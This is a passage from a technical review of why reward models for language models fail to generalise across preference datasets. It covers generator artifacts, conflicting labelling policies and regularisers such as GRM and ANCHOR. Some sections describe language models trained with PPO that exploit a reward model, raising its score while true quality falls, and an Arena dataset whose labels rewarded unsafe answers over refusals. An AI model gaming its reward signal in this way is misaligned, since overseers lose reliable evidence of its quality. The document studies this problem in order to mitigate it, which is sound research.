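| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The original data did best for every model, but it differs from the single pairs in its generators and its use of a judge. The third column is the closest to a test of pooling alone, since it mixes generators already used in the single pairs. It scored only 0.2 points higher than single pairs on average. The nine-generator pool scored 0.6 points higher, but it includes different models, so response quality changed too. Nearly all of that gain comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and on the other six benchmarks the pool did no better than single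 pairs on average.

The evidence that data from a single pair of generators contains strong shortcuts is more convincing. During training, models told chosen from rejected responses about 27 points more accurately on this data than on the original data, but they improved less on the benchmarks. Length explains part of this, since the chosen response was longer in 82% of response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the original data. Responses in the OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length, but formatting still distinguished them. On school mathematics problems, a classifier using only 11 formatting features separated the two sets of responses with an AUROC of 83% for one OLMo pair and 100% for another pair of generators.

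Curci and colleagues treat the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses as fixed across their datasets, but did not control it directly. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) points out that the difference in ability between two generators poorly predicts the difference in quality within any particular pair of their responses, because that difference can vary widely from pair to pair.

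The experiment also used DPO and measured the abilities of the resulting language models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a separate reward model would lose on another dataset. The loss might be smaller, since Lin and colleagues found that DPO models ranked pairs from their own source about as well as separate reward models did, but were 3 points less accurate than them on average on other datasets, and 7 points in the worst case. But the formula for the shortcut's accuracy describes the data, so it applies whichever method a developer uses. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* found that separate reward models also pick up such cues. They learned which language models usually win and did worse when one model had written both responses.

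### Datasets that reward opposite features

Movva and colleagues compared annotators' preferences across five datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Reddit comments from SHP, and Arena, whose votes come from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They removed questions with objectively correct answers. They then used a language model to mark which response had more of each of 12 features in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. For each feature, they estimated how much it changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

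Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. Arena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM it hurt a response more than any other feature did.

These reversals could occur even if the annotators had the same tastes. People wrote the Reddit comments, and their jokes may be funnier than a chatbot's. The same person might also enjoy a joke in reply to a light question but dislike it in reply to a request for medical help. Annotators received the same instructions for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, but the responses were generated in different ways, so even these two datasets are hard to compare.

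The conflict over refusals is clearer. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals and found that people had overwhelmingly chosen unsafe responses over proper refusals. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 14 points.

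Movva and colleagues then tested the effect of the labels by changing them while keeping the prompts and responses fixed. A reward model trained on the original Arena data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in the other subjects. The labels on those pairs had therefore caused much of the failure, though the remaining errors may have other causes.

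People also disagree within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Annotators differed much more on this than on any other preference in the study.

### Why one reward cannot fit both groups

Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same pair of responses, A and B. In the larger group, which provides 60% of the labels, people choose A 90% of the time. In the smaller group they choose A only 10% of the time. Overall, A wins

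$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$$

of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$. This reward model agrees with 90% of the larger group's labels and 10% of the smaller group's. Its loss is 0.680, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both responses the same reward. Two separate reward models, one for each group, would both have a loss of 0.325.

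Better features cannot close this gap, because a reward model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the response, which are identical for both groups. Whatever features it uses, it must give each response the same reward for both groups. If the larger group were the source and the smaller group the target, a perfectly trained reward model would predict the target group's labels for this pair correctly 10% of the time, even without any artifact.

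*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves a related impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, and illustrates how the language model can serve the majority while ignoring the minority. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that standard reward models often give one response a decisively higher reward even when annotators are divided, although in theory the difference would be small and would signal the disagreement. It also reports that such divisions often reflect different perspectives and not just noise.

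A reward model can learn both preferences if its input states which one applies. For the benchmark *RMGAP*, a language model wrote a separate prompt to suit each of four responses. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits a prompt that asks for the precise legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70% of such response pairs correctly, so stating the preference doesn't ensure that current models will apply it.

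### Diagnosing a drop in accuracy

A developer can separate a shift in inputs from a shift in labelling policy by asking annotators to label a sample of pairs from the target dataset under the source dataset's rules. If the annotators agree with the target's labels where the reward model does not, the policy is the same and the reward model has failed on unfamiliar inputs. If they agree with the reward model, the two datasets have different policies.

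The developer also needs to know how consistent the annotators are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each judgement independently matches a person's lasting preference with probability $c$, two judgements agree with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $c$ is 0.8. Even a reward model that predicted everyone's lasting preferences perfectly would then match only 80% of the labels. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the inconsistency may not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in annotators' state while they work distort the labels systematically.

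| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are concentrated in subjects that are rare in the source | Shift in prompts | Have the source's generators answer the target's prompts and label the pairs by the source's rules. Accuracy stays low. |
| Errors are concentrated in responses from generators absent from the source | Shift in responses, or an artifact of the source's generators | Have the new generators answer the source's prompts and label the pairs by the source's rules. Accuracy falls. |
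| Accuracy hardly changes when the prompt does | The reward model makes little use of the prompt | Swap prompts between pairs whose correct label depends on the prompt. The rankings stay the same. |
| Accuracy is well below 50% on pairs that differ in one feature | Opposite labelling policies, or an artifact that reverses in the target | Have annotators label those pairs by the source's rules. They side with the reward model if the policies differ, and with the target's labels if it is an artifact. |
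| Even a reward model trained on the target has low accuracy there | Label noise, or groups with conflicting preferences | Have the same people judge the pairs again. They contradict themselves if it is noise. If it is conflict, they are consistent but disagree with one another. |

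## Preserving pretrained features with a text-generation loss

A developer with preference pairs from only one source cannot check a reward model against the datasets it will meet later. One remedy that needs no other data is to make the model keep predicting text while it learns to score responses. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A pretrained language model's hidden states contain features that help to judge many kinds of text, including kinds absent from the source.
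2. Fine-tuning with a randomly initialised reward head distorts these features.
3. A reward model generalises to new responses through its hidden states, so distorting them lowers its accuracy on other datasets.

If all three are true, training that preserves the features should improve transfer.

### How a random head distorts features

The second premise comes from research on image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only a linear head on the frozen backbone.

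They explain the distortion with a linear network, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. Training changes $B$ only in the directions that the training inputs cover. The features of an input in any other direction stay the same, but the head applied to them changes.

For example, say each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained layer computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, which already equals the correct output, and the head multiplies it by $v$. In the source, $x_2$ is always zero. Linear probing gives $v=1$, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from $v=0$ increases $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1, which happens at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$ if the steps are very small. The fine-tuned network makes no errors on the source, but because $b_2$ is still 1, it outputs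 0.79 for the input $(0,1)$, where the correct answer is 1.

Kumar and colleagues proved that in linear networks with good enough pretrained features, this error on unfamiliar inputs persists throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove it. Their lower bound on the error is larger when the initial head is further from the correct one. They therefore recommend training the head alone first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, fine-tuning would then start at $v=1$, where the source error is already zero and nothing needs to change.

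They tested the three methods on six image datasets and ten targets:

| Method | Accuracy on the source | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two targets, both of which closely resemble their source. Even when the researchers used target data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

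The measured changes in features only partly support the theory. On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. In the linear theory, features in unfamiliar directions do not move at all, but the target features moved 89% as far as the source features. Training the head first made both distances about 20 times smaller.

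### How a reward model generalises through hidden states

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, provide evidence for the third premise. They compared explicit reward models, which have a reward head, with implicit ones, which compute the reward from the probability a language model gives to the response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

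Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO produces reward models of this kind.

Suppose an explicit reward model with a frozen backbone takes one training step on a preference pair. The reward of any other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big\rangle$$

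where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The response gains reward if its hidden state aligns better with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Its wording matters only through its hidden state, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains reward too.

In an implicit model, the change also depends on the particular tokens. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can lose reward.

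Razin and colleagues tested this with four chosen responses that agreed with a statement and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%.

They then trained six language models as both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback. The table gives average accuracy.

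| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback with paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row is evidence against the third premise. Relying on hidden states helped when the wording changed, but the implicit models scored ten points higher than the explicit ones on new subjects, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. When they trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of model scored about 51% on general chat and code, so pretrained features did not help the explicit model trained on mathematics judge those subjects.

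The formula for $\Delta r$ also applies to artifacts. If the chosen response has headings and the rejected one does not, the difference between their hidden states may include a direction that represents headings. Other responses with headings then tend to gain reward. Preserving the hidden states would preserve this direction too.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, developed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). GRM keeps the pretrained model's output layer, or language head, and adds the reward head beside it, so both heads read the same hidden states. The training loss combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a text-generation loss:

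$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default. The second term discourages changes to the backbone that help to rank the source pairs but make the text harder to predict.

Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses. In the formulas below, $\pi$ is the probability from the language head and $\beta$ is 0.1.

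| Version | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$ |
| DPO without a reference model | $-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}\right)$ |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big)$ |

The two DPO versions train the language head to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The SFT version trains it only to make the chosen response more likely. The SFT version uses the least compute because it needs neither the rejected response nor a second copy of the model.

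These losses come from imagining an adversary that trains a language model to exploit the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The reward model should then minimise its own loss plus the best result the adversary can achieve:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

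The constant $\gamma$ sets the importance of the adversary, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversary's best language model has a known form:

$$\pi^*_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward and substituting it into part of the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss. Substituting it into the adversary's term, and assuming that the chosen responses have an average reward of zero, gives a loss that raises their probability. The adversary then gains least when its best strategy is to produce responses like the chosen ones.

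The derivation motivates GRM but does not guarantee that it resists an adversary. In the derivation, the reward function fully determines $\pi^*_\theta$. GRM replaces $\pi^*_\theta$ with a separate language head that shares only the hidden states with the reward head. The language head can therefore learn to predict the chosen responses while the reward head still rewards an artifact. The text-generation loss also lets the hidden states change as long as they remain useful for predicting text, unlike methods that directly keep them close to the pretrained model's hidden states.

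### Accuracy on other datasets

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data. They tested them on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The ensemble averages the rewards of three separately trained models.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
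|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary reward model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM, DPO | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| 400,000 | GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9% | 79.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary reward model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
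| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM, SFT | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

When trained on 400,000 preference pairs, the SFT version of GRM beat the ordinary reward model by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench, but by only 1.1 on the source dataset. With 40,000 pairs, the gains were 8.4, 3.9 and 2.7 points, respectively. The ensemble did slightly better than GRM on MT-Bench with the larger training set, but it requires training three models.

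Freezing the backbone preserves the pretrained features completely but gives by far the lowest source accuracy. Ten times more data did not help, so the features, rather than the number of pairs, probably limited accuracy. At least for this small model, training has to adapt the hidden states as well as preserve them.

Yang and colleagues also trained on just 8,000 pairs to look for the distortion that Kumar and colleagues had described. The ordinary model scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, below the frozen model's 68.8%, as the theory predicts. On MT-Bench the two scored almost the same (67.7% and 67.6%). With 40,000 or more pairs, the ordinary model beat the frozen one on both targets. Any harm from distortion therefore outweighed the benefit of fine-tuning only on HHH-Alignment with the smallest training set. With the same 8,000 pairs, GRM beat both models, scoring 71.9% on HHH-Alignment and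 69.8% on MT-Bench.

To test whether GRM works by preserving general features, the researchers replaced the chosen responses in the text-generation loss with pretraining text from web pages, scientific papers and books. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as using the chosen responses, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, and the gain was about half the usual size. General text should preserve general features at least as well as the chosen responses do, so part of GRM's benefit on small datasets may come from learning more about those responses.

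GRM's reward head in these tests has an extra layer, which the ordinary model lacks. However, setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes only the text-generation loss, gave worse results on the targets. GRM also improved RewardBench scores when it had the same linear head as the ordinary model:

| Model | Training pairs | Ordinary | GRM, SFT, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.5% |
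| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2% | 78.3% |

More than half of the ten-point gain in the last row comes from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence in the training labels, raised reasoning accuracy to 79.7%, so most of the improvement on reasoning did not require a text-generation loss.

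The weight $\alpha$ must be chosen carefully, because 0.1 was already too high for good transfer. In a variant with the standard SFT loss and 40,000 pairs, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.001 raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 72.4% to 80.7%. Source accuracy also rose, from 69.7% to 70.8%, so a developer could have chosen the smaller value without target data.

### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

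Yang and colleagues next tested whether GRM is harder to exploit. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard of quality, had it relabel 20,000 pairs, and trained other reward models on those labels. Each trained model then chose among up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Scores under the true standard start from zero for a single response. With 405 responses, those chosen by the 7B GRM scored about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary 7B model.

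When a language model was trained with PPO against an ordinary reward model, its true score began to fall early, even as the reward it was optimising rose. With GRM, both scores rose. GPT-4o compared the final language models on 100 prompts. With the 2B reward models, it preferred the GRM-trained language model in 68% of cases and the other in 27%. With the 7B reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%. The researchers omitted PPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, which makes exploiting the reward model easier than in normal practice.

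GRM was also more robust when 25% of the training labels were reversed at random. But real labelling errors are often systematic, and a text-generation loss provides no signal about whether a consistent pattern in the labels is wrong.

These experiments measure resistance to optimisation more than transfer between datasets. The reward model used as the ground truth was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and the prompts came from the same collection. An artifact common to the whole collection could therefore raise both the GRM's score and the score treated as true.

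### Results with narrower sources

Yang and colleagues trained on Unified-Feedback, which pools several datasets, and this is the main limitation of their evidence for a developer who has only one. Prompts, generators and annotators vary across the pool, so a feature peculiar to one part is less predictive overall. The gains on HHH-Alignment may not carry over to a reward model trained only on HelpSteer3, for example.

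The closest single-source evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' HAF, which also has both heads. HAF's average gain on other datasets is 2.3 points, or 0.7 without the model trained on Alpaca Human Pref.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses the SFT version of GRM as a baseline for its own method, which aligns source and target data. It trains Gemma 2B models on much narrower sources than Unified-Feedback. In the first two rows below, each source is one Reddit forum from SHP.

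| Source and target | Number of tests | Ordinary reward model | With text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai or Chinese translations | 9 | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| Formally rewritten posts to the noisy originals | 3 | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 3 | 84.3% | 74.7% |

The text-generation loss improved accuracy in three of these 15 tests, made no difference in two and reduced it in ten. On noisy science questions, for instance, accuracy was 61% with the loss and 63% without it. Each Reddit test has only about 1,000 pairs, so many of the individual differences are too small to be reliable.

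The losses are much larger with ten examples, such as 74% against 82% on one of the three sets. This contradicts a simple reading of Yang and colleagues' results, in which GRM helps more as the training set shrinks. But their smallest training set had 8,000 pairs, and the trend need not continue down to ten. The source and target in this test also come from the same dataset, so it measures how well a model learns from very few examples, not how well it handles a domain shift.

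The text-generation loss did help in a fourth setting, where Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on short fragments of student arguments and tested them on full essays. It raised the correlation with human scores from 0.516 to 0.567, close to the 0.577 of their own method, which also used unlabelled essays. But a model trained on scored essays reached 0.857.

Wu and Choudhury argue that regularising with a text-generation loss does not guarantee that a reward model learns the right preferences for the target. This is because the loss contains no information about the target or about which source features are artifacts.

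### Controlling the size of hidden states

Later work looked at a different change in the hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the fact that a linear head without a constant term computes

$$r(x,y) = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h(x,y)\rVert\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head and the hidden state. They found that the length of $w$ hardly changes in training. The Bradley–Terry loss instead widens the difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses, and the lengths of the hidden states become more and more uneven. Hong and colleagues consider this the main cause of overfitting in reward models. Their remedy adds the squared average reward of each training batch to the loss:

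$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) + r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their explanation for why this works is doubtful. They argue that the penalty acts on each extreme reward in proportion to its size, but the formula penalises only the average, so rewards of 10 and −10 cancel out. Nevertheless, the lengths of the hidden states became more even in their experiments.

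The reward models were trained on UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with labels from another reward model, and tested on prompts absent from training. For one ordinary reward model, the rank correlation with the labelling model was 0.705 on responses from the 17 generators used in training and 0.587 on responses from four new ones. The penalty gave the best agreement of the methods compared, for both old and new generators. Because the same model supplied all the labels, the test measures generalization to new responses but not to a different labelling policy.

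On the benchmark RM-Bench, the penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs, which differ subtly, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. In reinforcement learning, 8-billion-parameter reward models with the penalty led to responses that were 40% shorter and won 7% more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers. The penalty may therefore have made a preference for length harder to exploit, even though it did not improve average accuracy.

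## Anchoring hidden states to the pretrained model

ANCHOR (Representation Anchoring) directly penalises changes in a reward model's hidden states, which a text-generation loss restrains only indirectly. Le and colleagues developed it for weak-to-strong training, in which a large student model learns from a smaller teacher's labels. They suspect that this training moves the student's hidden states towards features specific to the source dataset, and that keeping the states near their pretrained values will help the student judge other datasets.

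Similar penalties already existed for image models. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) measured what a model had forgotten by training linear classifiers on its frozen features before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on satellite photographs lowered the classifiers' accuracy on eight other image datasets by an average of 5.7 points. With a penalty on the distance between the old and new features, that accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and accuracy on the satellite photographs hardly changed. The penalty used only the satellite photographs, yet it also kept the features of other images close to their original values. A developer with a single preference dataset would need the same to happen with text.

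### How ANCHOR works

1. Before training, make a frozen copy of the pretrained strong model.
2. For each pair, run both responses, with their prompt, through the student and the frozen copy. Record the last layer's hidden states.
3. Mask out the prompt tokens and any padding (filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long), so that only response tokens count.
4. Average the squared differences between the two models' hidden states, and add the result to the preference loss.
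5. After training, discard the frozen copy.

The distance for one response is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{\sum_t m_t\,\lVert h_{\theta,t}(x,y) - h_{\text{ref},t}(x,y)\rVert^2}{d\,\sum_t m_t}$$

where $h_{\theta,t}$ and $h_{\text{ref},t}$ are the student's and the frozen copy's hidden states at token $t$, $d$ is the number of values in a hidden state, and $m_t$ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for all others. For a pair of responses $a$ and $b$, the full loss is

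$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big] + \lambda\big[D(x,a) + D(x,b)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's probability that $a$ is better, $p$ is the student's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchoring.

Suppose a response has two tokens, each with a hidden state of two values. If training changes the first hidden state by $(1,0)$ and the second by $(0,2)$, the squared distances are 1 and 4, and $D$ is $5/(2\times2) = 1.25$. If $D$ is 0.75 for the other response, the two add up to 2, and the penalty is 0.0002 at $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the value Le and colleagues chose. The preference loss starts at about 0.69, so the penalty is tiny by comparison unless the hidden states change a great deal. Logging the penalty during training would show how much it contributes.

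ANCHOR's penalty is also partly an indirect limit on how far the weights can change. A reward head normally uses only the final token's hidden state, one of about 389 in an average chosen response from HelpSteer3. Anchoring the last layer's hidden states at earlier tokens affects the reward only because all tokens pass through the same weights. Repeating the training with the penalty applied only to the final token would show whether that token's hidden state is the one that matters.

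Running the frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time and requires more memory, but the finished reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, a developer who uses it could compute the reference hidden states by switching off the added matrices, without storing a second model.

### Accuracy on other datasets

The table compares ANCHOR with the Naive method, which uses the same weak labels without the penalty. The last column shows the strong model trained on the source's gold labels, also without the penalty.

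| Student | Source | Target | Weak teacher | Naive | ANCHOR | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1% | 62.7% | 66.6% | 64.7% |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 64.3% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 67.4% | 67.6% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
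| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 61.6% | 67.2% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 88.0% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 93.2% |

ANCHOR beat the Naive method in 17 of the 24 combinations of student, source and target, and did worse in the other seven. The average gain was 0.9 points overall, with averages of 1.6 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 accounted for almost half of the total gain, and without it the average would be 0.6. Le and colleagues had also used that student to choose $\lambda$, although they compared candidate values by accuracy on HelpSteer3 validation data, not on the targets.

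They also compared ANCHOR with SEAM and with a confidence-based method, which adds a loss that reinforces the student's own predictions so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. They report that ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on three measures, WRG, AOG and NTS. Some of the gains behind that count do not match the paper's accuracies, and recalculating them gives 36. The comparisons also overlap, since AOG and NTS are often equal. On target accuracy alone, ANCHOR was best in 11 of 24 cases, SEAM in seven, the Naive method in four and the confidence-based method in two.

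The clearest failure is Qwen's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the anchored student is less accurate than a teacher with about a fifth of its parameters. Anchoring seems to hurt on this pair, since accuracy was 54.3% at $\lambda = 10^{-2}$, 56.8% at $10^{-4}$ and 59.4% with no penalty. But it is not the only problem, since the model trained on gold labels without anchoring reached only 58.4%. Le and colleagues also argue that overly strong anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy was low even with the weakest penalty they tried.

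### Comparison with simpler restraints

Any method that makes the student learn less from its source might reduce overfitting, whether or not hidden states have a special role. Le and colleagues therefore tested several simpler restraints:

- Weight interpolation scales down the finished Naive update, so that the weights lie between their pretrained and fine-tuned values.
- Early stopping ends training when accuracy on source validation data stops improving.
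- A smaller LoRA adapter, of rank 8 instead of 16, limits the changes that training can make.
- L2-SP penalises changes in the weights.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, introduced L2-SP for image models. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which can erase what a pretrained model has learned. L2-SP pulls them towards their starting point (hence "SP") with the penalty

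$$\Omega(\theta) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_{\text{old}}^{0}\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \theta_{\text{new}}\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights that the pretrained model already had, $\theta_{\text{old}}^{0}$ are their original values, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are newly added weights, such as those of a reward head. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two parts.

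Two models can behave differently despite having similar weights, or compute nearly the same outputs with very different weights. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore penalised changes in features instead, and in their experiments this preserved more of the original model's abilities than L2-SP did.

These are the accuracies of Llama students trained on HelpSteer3:

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
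|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Weight interpolation, 75% of the update | 75.4% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| Early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| Smaller adapter | 75.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| Confidence-based | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| L2-SP, strength $10^{-3}$ | 76.3% | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| L2-SP, strength $10^{-4}$ | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| L2-SP, strength $10^{-5}$ | 76.3% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
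| ANCHOR, $\lambda=10^{-2}$ | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |
| ANCHOR, $\lambda=10^{-3}$ | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| ANCHOR, $\lambda=10^{-4}$ | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| ANCHOR on middle layers, $\lambda=10^{-4}$ | 76.2% | 57.4% | 72.1% |

Every restraint improved on the Naive method on both targets, so part of ANCHOR's benefit comes simply from restraining the student. L2-SP at $10^{-5}$ achieved about three-quarters of ANCHOR's average gain on the two targets. ANCHOR's remaining advantage of 1.2 points comes from one experiment with one model and one source, so it is weak evidence that constraining hidden states is better than constraining weights. Settling this would require running L2-SP on all 12 combinations of student and source.

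When Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping, the smaller adapter and interpolation all gave lower accuracy than the Naive method on the source and both targets. ANCHOR raised accuracy by 3.4 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.5 on UltraFeedback but lowered it by 2.6 on Anthropic Helpful. These results are stronger evidence than the Llama results that ANCHOR does more than shorten or scale down training, but they do not include L2-SP.

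Smaller updates from weight interpolation performed very poorly. With a quarter of the Naive update, the Llama student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell to 52%, barely above chance. This is probably because the reward head had adapted to the fully trained hidden states and could not accurately score hidden states closer to the pretrained ones. The poor results may therefore be weak evidence about whether the hidden states themselves are useful. Retraining the head after interpolation would make the comparison fairer.

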